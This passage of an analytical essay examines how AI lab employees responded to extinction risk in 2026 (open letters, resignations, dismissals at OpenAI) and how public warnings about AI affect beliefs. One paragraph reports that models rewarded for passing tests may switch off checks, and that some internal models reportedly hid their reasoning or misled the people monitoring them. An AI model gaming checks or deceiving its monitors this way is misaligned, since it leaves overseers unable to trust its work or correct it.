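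Their employers had little reason to object. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI published a statement in support, which is reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, whereas OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 were criticising theirs. Yet 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names, compared with six of 13 (46%) in 2024.

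### What share of staff signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a list of signatories saved on launch day by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The share of staff this represents depends on headcounts, which change quickly. For example, one researcher who joined Anthropic in October 2024, more than three years after its founding, still calls himself an early employee. The table shows the share for three possible sizes of each company.

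| Employer | Signatories at launch | Share if 2,000 staff | Share if 4,000 staff | Share if 8,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 17% | 8% | 4% |

A larger share of employees had therefore signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI, unless Anthropic had more than 1.6 times as many employees. At any of these sizes, most employees of both companies had not signed.

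Google's 191 signatories were less than 0.2% of its well over 100,000 employees, but the comparison is unfair because most of those employees do not develop AI. If 5,000 of them did, and all the signatories came from that group, about 4% of the group would have signed. Meta's 62 signatories were also a tiny fraction of its tens of thousands of employees.

These percentages are weak evidence of what the people who did not sign think. If 60% of a company's staff agree with a statement and a third of those who agree sign it, 20% of staff will sign. The same share will sign if only 25% agree but four-fifths of them sign. A 20% signing rate could therefore come from a company where most staff are worried or from one where only a minority are.

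Some people who had not signed the statement on the first day signed later. thezvi counted 1,224 signatories a day after launch, and the programmer Willison cited 1,324 in early August, 190 more than at launch. Others may have disagreed with the statement, thought it too weak, disliked open letters or feared attention. To distinguish these reasons, a researcher would need to survey a random sample of staff anonymously, including people who never sign anything.

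A signature is also weak evidence of how strongly someone feels. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee, on the same list as his chief executive. Six weeks later he resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from very large amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the start of Coxon's statement of 8 September, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more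 than 100 million people overnight. Neither company replied immediately to her request for comment.

He gave a different explanation for each company. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were, so they had to get there first. If he is right, explaining the risk of extinction might change some minds at OpenAI, but Anthropic's employees would already be familiar with it.

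Coxon was judging thousands of colleagues, most of whom he cannot have known well. The 330 OpenAI signatures are some evidence against his judgement, as is the "existential debate" inside OpenAI about the pace of the race, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But someone can sign a statement without having taken the danger to heart, so Coxon could still be right.

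*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees then supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, said that employees were more concerned the more senior they were. He wrote that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

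Their support was harder to dismiss than a resignation, because they still worked for the company and had something to lose. But they agreed with Coxon mainly about the danger, and people who agree that a technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone can still disagree about whether to help build it. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly.

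Marks's remark about seniority, if correct, is evidence against the idea that concern is strongest among junior staff who don't understand the business. The chief scientists' names on *Pacing the Frontier* fit his impression. But senior people can also speak more freely, so an observer might notice their concern more even if junior staff were equally concerned.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Hubinger and Marks spoke about the risk in general, but employees take a bigger chance if they discuss how a particular model works. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company accused them of breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.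 OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The investigation began after a September article about the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The design reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. The three deny leaking anything. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says they had warned colleagues about designs that would make AI systems more capable but harder to understand and control. They also said OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

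It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI did have a secret to protect, and Anthropic has a similar rule that lets staff share most information with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but not the models' designs. However, Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job.

The effect on colleagues depends only partly on who is right. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell how much they may say to an outside evaluator, so the safe choice is to say less than the rules allow. Wang warned readers that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In April 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*,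 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless document with outside researchers.

### Unnamed staff in November

Employees kept talking to reporters after the dismissals, but many would not give their names. In November 2026 Axios cited more than two dozen sources describing growing alarm inside OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

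One problem comes from reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model when its work passes a test. A capable model may find a way to pass without doing the work, such as by switching off a check, and the reward then makes it more likely to do so again. Developers hope to catch this by reading the reasoning the model writes as it works. But some internal models have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is true, developers cannot rely on their main way of detecting the cheating.

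In a reply reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security. In these replies, neither company disputed the technical problems.

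Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety and had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Marks had written two months earlier that senior employees were the most concerned. Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers and Axios's sources meant business leaders, or if executives are very worried but still make commercial decisions their staff consider reckless.

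Two dozen sources show that serious internal dissent existed, but not how common it was. People who contact a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, and a source "familiar with internal discussions" may not be an employee. Daily Sabah wrote that "many employees" had doubts, but a count of unnamed sources cannot support that claim.

### Why employees stay silent or stay in their jobs

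Employees have a financial reason to keep quiet about risks and to stay in their jobs. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who hold equity lose money if a warning persuades investors or governments that the company must slow down, even if nobody punishes them for speaking up. They also lose any unvested equity if they leave.

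But equity seems better at explaining why employees keep working on AI than why some of them believe the risk is small. Amodei and other founders presumably hold some of the largest stakes, and they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows that people with a great deal to gain from AI can still say it is dangerous. Signing required little sacrifice, so it does not show that they would accept a large loss for safety.

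Contracts and the fear of dismissal can keep employees from speaking, but not from leaving. An employee can also leave quietly, for ordinary reasons or with private objections, and outsiders would never hear about it. Journalists count only the departures of people who were willing to explain themselves.

Loyalty is harder to measure. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in late summer 2026, recalls calling its culture a "hive mind" when he worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on his criticisms. He still believes that the company recruits altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. An employee who admires her colleagues may reasonably take their calm as a sign that things are under control, but if they are relying on her calm in the same way, nobody has checked whether things are under control.

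Many employees may also believe that leaving would change nothing. If a company can replace a pretraining researcher within a few weeks, her departure barely delays its next model. Her leaving may even reduce the number of concerned people inside. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophe. If 100 of them resign and only 20 of their replacements share the worry, the worried share falls from 30% to 22%. The worried employees who remain would find it harder to win an argument about safety.

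This reasoning leaves out the effect a resignation can have through publicity. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic could replace his labour, but his posts reached an enormous audience, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by saying he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. A tenth or twentieth researcher who resigns with the same warning will probably get less attention.

Ordinary software workers face similar obstacles. In *It's about power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 of them and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Their organisations' incentives and their own insecurity, such as the fear of losing a job, hindered workers' attempts to resolve these concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers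 often could not get a problem fixed. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to notice ethical problems is not enough, because many already notice them but lack the power to act on them.

People who volunteer for a study of ethical concerns are more likely to have them, so the study cannot establish how common such concerns are. It also covers many kinds of software work, not just AI. Leading AI researchers are much harder to replace than most programmers and should have more bargaining power. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies do respond to objections from staff, partly because many employees want to do the right thing and partly because companies fear losing talent. If so, a junior contractor has more reason than a research lead to believe that one person can do nothing, but either would have more influence by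 objecting with colleagues.

Finally, some employees disagree that the danger is large, or think that their company is handling it well. They are not suppressing worries, and they have little reason to resign. In the University College London survey, industry and university researchers gave similar answers. This is some evidence that working for a company does not make people ignore the risk, although the survey was not limited to the leading AI companies.

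### The case for working inside, and Zarkesh's objection

An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone can still have a serious argument for helping to build it. If several companies will develop powerful AI whatever she does, it is better for the most careful one to be ahead. That company can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models before anyone else has them, show that safety measures are practical, and speak to governments with authority. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and argues that the leading developer's advances in safety eventually spread to its rivals. Careful employees also have a reason to stay, because if they all left, careless people would make the decisions.

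The argument can be written as a comparison of risks. Let *p* be the probability that the careful company leads, *c* the risk of catastrophe if it does, *r* the risk if a less careful rival leads, and *b* the risk if the careful company had never existed. Its existence makes the world safer if

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* < *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 20%, and that the careful company has an even chance of leading and would lower the risk to 15% if it did. If its existence makes no difference to what its rivals do, *r* is also 20% and the overall risk is 17.5%, so the company has made the world safer. But a strong new competitor may cause everyone to hurry. If that adds four percentage points to the risk whoever leads, *c* is 19%, *r* is 24% and the overall risk is 21.5%, which is higher than it would have been without the company, even though the company is still the most careful in the field.

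These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They illustrate why Anthropic's supporters have to believe both that it is more careful than OpenAI and that this care lowers the risk at least as much as competition from Anthropic raises it.

Zarkesh (2026) led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he argues that staff who believe Anthropic is the most responsible developer have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. This makes compromises on safety easier to justify, because each one seems better than letting a worse company win. In the formula, *c* then rises towards *r*, and the reason for wanting Anthropic ahead disappears.

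He supports this with the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research that made models more capable. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh thought the bar for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind was disturbingly high.

Anthropic did change its strategy, but there is another possible explanation. It may have learned that it could not study the most dangerous behaviour without the most capable models, or that governments would not listen to a company with outdated ones. The explanations lead to different predictions about what the company will do when safety conflicts with keeping its lead. Delaying the pretraining of a model is some evidence of restraint, as is Amodei's announcement on 2 December that Anthropic would take several steps to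 slow development of its next generation of models. But if Anthropic stays ahead despite a delay, the delay does not show whether it would accept falling behind.

Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, has turned potential partners into enemies. A company that hopes to lead by example needs competitors willing to follow it. He admits that he was prejudiced against Altman while he worked at Anthropic. His view changed after three months of conversations with people outside the company, but many of them may have shared his doubts, so he may have corrected one group's bias or adopted another's.

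His objection concerns whether Anthropic should exist, which does not settle whether a particular employee should leave. A pretraining researcher like Coxon makes the models more capable, so the case for her job depends heavily on whether Anthropic should be ahead. Someone who looks for dangerous behaviour in finished models might reduce the risk even at a company she thinks should never have started. She would still have to ask whether her work makes the company's other activities easier to defend, and whether managers act on what she finds.

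Wiblin wants employees to object loudly inside their companies and, in some cases, to resign and speak publicly. For example, he urged Anthropic's staff to oppose a draft law that the company promoted privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single federal court. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it after fierce public criticism, but it is unclear how much internal pressure contributed.

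Zarkesh urged his former colleagues to spend more time talking to people at other AI companies, but he did not ask them to resign. He also wanted Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

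## Attempts to raise awareness, and what they changed

While employees were warning about AI from inside the companies, scientists, writers and campaigners were warning the public through statements, books, articles and videos. Some of these reached very large audiences. A few researchers have tested whether such warnings change people's beliefs, but hardly anyone has tested whether they change behavior.

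### Statements, a book and videos

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

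The one-sentence May statement asked for the least and had the most powerful signatories. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It did not commit them to anything, so an executive could sign it and keep training new models. The pause letter asked for a six-month pause, which an observer could check, and no leading company complied.

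*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the May statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Neither figure shows that the statement persuaded anyone, because no pollster had asked the same question before it appeared.

The statements attracted attention. In June 2023 the cover of *Time* read "The End of Humanity", according to *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Freethink article critical of the coverage. But internet searches suggest that the public's curiosity was brief. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the May statement appeared, but from a very low base. An international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on these searches.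 Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news reports linked a California teenager's suicide to his conversations with a chatbot.

Search data are a rough guide, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who read the statement in a newspaper and found it convincing had no particular reason to search for "AI extinction" online.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. In a critical response, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) breaks the book's argument into three steps: AI systems improve themselves rapidly, this produces superintelligence, and the superintelligence has goals that are lethal to people. El Louadi examines each step separately because the conclusion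 depends on all three.

Campaigning groups have used the news media and online video. The Existential Risk Observatory has placed four articles in *Time* and about 35 elsewhere. Some online interviews about extinction risk have had millions of views, and the YouTube star PewDiePie made a video on the subject.

A video can reach a large audience but persuade few people, so view counts alone can be a misleading measure of its effect. Suppose a video about extinction gets a million views, but 900,000 of the viewers are already worried and watch it because they agree. If one in ten of the other 100,000 change their minds, the video persuades 10,000 people, or 1% of its audience. A second video with 200,000 views would persuade 20,000 people if half its viewers were new to the subject and one in five of those changed their minds.

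### The Harvard event

Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares gave the audience identical anonymous surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them.

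| 89 matched participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed that reducing it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Agreed strongly | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the median estimate as 50% before the event and 70% after, using the midpoints of the ranges people chose. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle raise their estimates. The mean rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

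Agreement on priority could not rise much either, because 93% of these people already agreed before Soares spoke. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the 96% mostly reflects who came. It is not an estimate of how many people in a randomly chosen audience would agree after the same talk. In a sceptical audience, agreement might rise less, or fall.

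People selected themselves a second time by deciding whether to complete both surveys. Forty people answered only the first, and some of them may have left early because they found the argument weak. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the share of people who raised theirs falls from 33% (29 of 89) to 22% (29 of 129).

There was also no control group, meaning similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Some people might have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Others may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after hearing the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. The organisers could have tested this by randomly inviting half of the people who wanted to attend to this event and the other half to one a week later, and sending both surveys to everyone on the first evening. If estimates rose by 6 points in the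 first group and 2 in the second, the event would account for about 4 points.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts' lack of increase can't be explained by their already being more worried. One explanation is that the talk contained arguments newcomers had not heard. But the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little before. This would produce some of the same pattern.

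Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. The paper describes its limits openly, but an outside researcher would be a better judge of whether his talks work. It would also help to question the audience again after several months and ask what they had done since. Gates did both with the AI researchers she interviewed, and far fewer reported doing something new than changing their beliefs.

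### Experiments with articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory began testing the effects of media coverage in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction, estimated the chance that AI would do so within a century, read an article or watched a video, and answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, meaning they named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before.

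That measure was almost certain to show an increase, because the Observatory grouped people who ranked AI lower afterwards with those who had not changed. If some participants shuffled their three answers at random, those who moved AI up would count as successes, and those who moved it down would not offset them. Participants also could not give an unprompted answer about extinction, because they had just watched a clip about AI destroying humanity.

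In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory compared seven more items, again testing each on 50 Americans. An article in The Economist raised awareness in 52% of the participants who read it, while two Fox News items did so in about 30%. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But with groups this small, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, and it compares the best of the seven items with nearly the worst. The items also differed in their arguments, in length and in whether they featured a well-known professor.

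An uncompromising message did not put these readers off. Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which called for shutting down advanced AI development altogether, raised their estimates of the probability of extinction by 11 percentage points, the largest increase. Another *Time* article, which argued that uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever, raised them by about 4 points.

The Observatory also asked about the pause letter's proposal. According to its *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share who said that laboratories should pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if they didn't do so increased from 22% to 35%. Participants also rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote in a referendum on the proposal, though no such referendum existed and the ratings didn't commit them to anything. The average rose by 1.5 points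 after Yudkowsky's essay and by 0.1 after the Fox News article.

All participants came from Prolific, and a reader of the first summary pointed out that its unweighted American volunteers were unusually educated and liberal. Neither experiment had a control group, which is a more basic weakness.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, an Oxford master's student, describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read nothing, a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, or a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised people's perception of the risk most, increasing the share who gave extinction risk the highest of seven ratings from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most.

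Support for a federal agency to regulate AI rose after each of the three articles. It was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work and found the article more credible. Even a terrified person has little reason to support a new agency if they think nothing can be done.

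Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The effects were fairly small, and nobody checked later whether they had done so. Johanna asks readers to treat her unpublished dissertation with caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results.

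Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that people's views changed substantially after they read excerpts from three articles warning of severe danger from AI. Their study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether it matters if articles describe AI as though it thinks and decides. Between January and May 2026, they gave most participants neutral articles with or without such language, and found little or no difference. They gave the warnings to a separate group to check that reading could change opinions at all. For several topics, including loss of human control, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, which made it harder for participants to remember an answer and nudge it in the expected direction.

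A warning can evidently change what people say they believe within an hour. But Hou's team paid each participant $16.50, tested whether they had understood what they read, and excluded those who scored badly. Outside an experiment, people can stop after the headline. They can also choose sources they already agree with, which Kahan's team had warned would happen with nanotechnology.

### The messages people say would move them

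Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, studied which warnings would make people act. They want the public to press governments for AI safety rules. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the superintelligence statement appeared, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the sample by age, education, 2024 vote and other characteristics.

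The survey used 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four at a time, chosen at random, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person did this 15 times. A message scored well if people often picked it as most likely to make them act and seldom as least likely.

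Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, and existential risk ranked last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which message people thought would motivate them more than the others on the screen, not whether they acted or, strictly speaking, intended to act. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 10% of people to sign a petition, a message about extinction would lead 9%, and the other messages would fall in between. If respondents knew this about themselves, they would always choose jobs as the best and extinction as the worst, and extinction would get the lowest possible score despite working almost as well. The scores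 would be the same if the extinction message led nobody to sign.

People may not know what would prompt them to act. Participants in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which did best in the test, could therefore lead more people to retrain than to write to Congress.

#### Why extinction came last

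Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can relate to their own experience. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, while no one has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

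The third explanation fits their results better than the first. Messages about children did well, even though focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves, which is a painful reminder of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better than messages about extinction. Something more specific than death probably put respondents off, and they may have thought extinction by AI unlikely. In the experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), participants considered AI much less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of causing job losses, bias or misinformation, but rated the impact of both as about equally serious if they happened.

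#### What changed in 2026

Some of the evidence behind the message test is now out of date. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that they saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. The Observatory's awareness figure then rose from 24% in December to 34% by the following summer. Trippenbach and colleagues also argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a message about AI escaping human control could cite a real one.

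Support for regulation was already growing before the break-in. 600 WREC's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June found a growing consensus for stronger rules, including among Republicans, who had been more sceptical of government intervention.

But these events may have raised concern about every kind of AI risk without changing how people rank them. In October 2026 far more Americans saw a high risk to jobs than a high risk of extinction, and the clearest political action that autumn was the vote to limit data centres, mostly for local reasons. If the researchers repeated their test today, I expect the extinction message would come closer to the jobs message but not overtake it. Repeating the test would be easy, since they already have the messages.

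### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think campaigners should not talk about extinction, because doing so draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The British House of Lords has said that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also argues that wealthy people in rich countries treat their own possible extinction as the most important risk, while poorer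 countries have already suffered from online disinformation.

The objection includes a testable psychological claim, that people who hear about extinction will care less about everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate risks or about benefits, or to see none. To keep the writing style consistent across topics, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

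Headlines about extinction increased the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reduce the belief that AI could cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it by 0.18 points. People in every group considered the immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe.

The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the effect was +0.11, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. This is compatible with a slight distraction, but not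 with one as large as the second experiment had suggested. The article's statement that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction is more accurate than its title.

Supporters of extinction warnings welcomed the study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it as proof that the common claim that such warnings distract from present problems "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

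Her caution is justified because the critics are also worried about institutions. A reader can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and devotes six to superintelligence has only four left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about deepfakes as before. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple form of the objection for individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, whereas the critics object to years of coverage.

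There are arguments on the institutional question, but less data. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the objection step by step. It argues that ChatGPT attracted investment, and that the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. It offers this as a simpler explanation than the critics' claim that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI seem powerful. It does accept that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves, and that abstract talk about systems that do not exist can do the same if the speaker plays down current problems. *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues that attention to extinction has probably not taken resources away from work on present harms.

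A researcher could investigate this by counting hearings, grants and regulators' staff for each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023. If money for work on bias fell while money for work on extinction rose, the critics would have a much stronger case. If both rose, extinction warnings might still have slowed the growth of funding for work on bias, so it would help to compare countries where the warnings got more attention with countries where they got less.

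### Stating the danger plainly or starting nearer home

People who think AI could cause extinction disagree about how to tell the public. Yudkowsky and Soares state the claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues would rather talk about jobs and children, because they think most people will reject the extinction claim.

They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Their strategy depends on these rules, because a government that had introduced them to protect teenagers could then use them against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda.

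They admit that this might not happen. Legislators could introduce age limits for chatbots, parents could be satisfied, and the campaign could end without any measure relevant to extinction. Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm takes different skills from checking whether a model is concealing its reasoning. Liability rules and whistleblower protections would transfer more easily. Whistleblower protections would have helped the OpenAI employees who wanted to report dangers that involved no illegal activity.

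Warning plainly about an extreme danger has an advantage when only that danger would justify the proposed remedy. Protecting teenagers from chatbots, for example, doesn't require an international ban on superintelligence. A voter who joined a campaign because of a message about jobs may leave when campaigners ask her to support such a ban, or feel that they misled her about their real aim. Campaigners who believe that everyone may die also risk seeming insincere if they talk mostly about employment, although someone can care about both.

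Each side can cite experiments, but the experiments measured different things. Yudkowsky's essay and Johanna's frightening article changed readers' beliefs and increased support for a pause. The existential-risk messages did badly when people compared them with messages about jobs and children. These results are compatible, because a short warning of extinction may considerably affect someone who reads nothing else, even if she would rank it last when comparing it with other messages.

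The audience also matters. Seismic had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and sorted them into twenty groups by attitude. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two as audiences because they are unusually likely to vote and take part in civic action. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry mainly about their own jobs and finances, so the advice to begin there suits them. The "World Guardians" mostly feel that their jobs are safe but worry about society, future generations and the use of AI in war, so a message about catastrophe might suit them better than one about employment, even if it does badly with the public as a whole.

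Wilson, who wants more public outreach on AI risk, argues that major social changes in the past happened because public sentiment shifted and forced institutions to respond, not because experts talked privately. Even if he is right, campaigners would still need to know which message would shift public sentiment. A campaign could test this by randomly assigning people to receive a message about jobs, children or extinction, or no message, and giving everyone the same link for writing to their representative about AI. It could then count the letters sent over the next three months and read what they asked for. The jobs message might produce twice as many letters as another, but if almost all of them asked for retraining schemes, a campaigner who wanted compulsory safety tests would do better with the other message.

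## Explanations for non-engagement, tested against the cases

Campaigners choose a message partly by guessing what is holding people back. A vivid story might help someone who cannot grasp how large the harm would be. Someone who has judged the risk small needs evidence, and someone who is waiting for colleagues to speak first may need neither.

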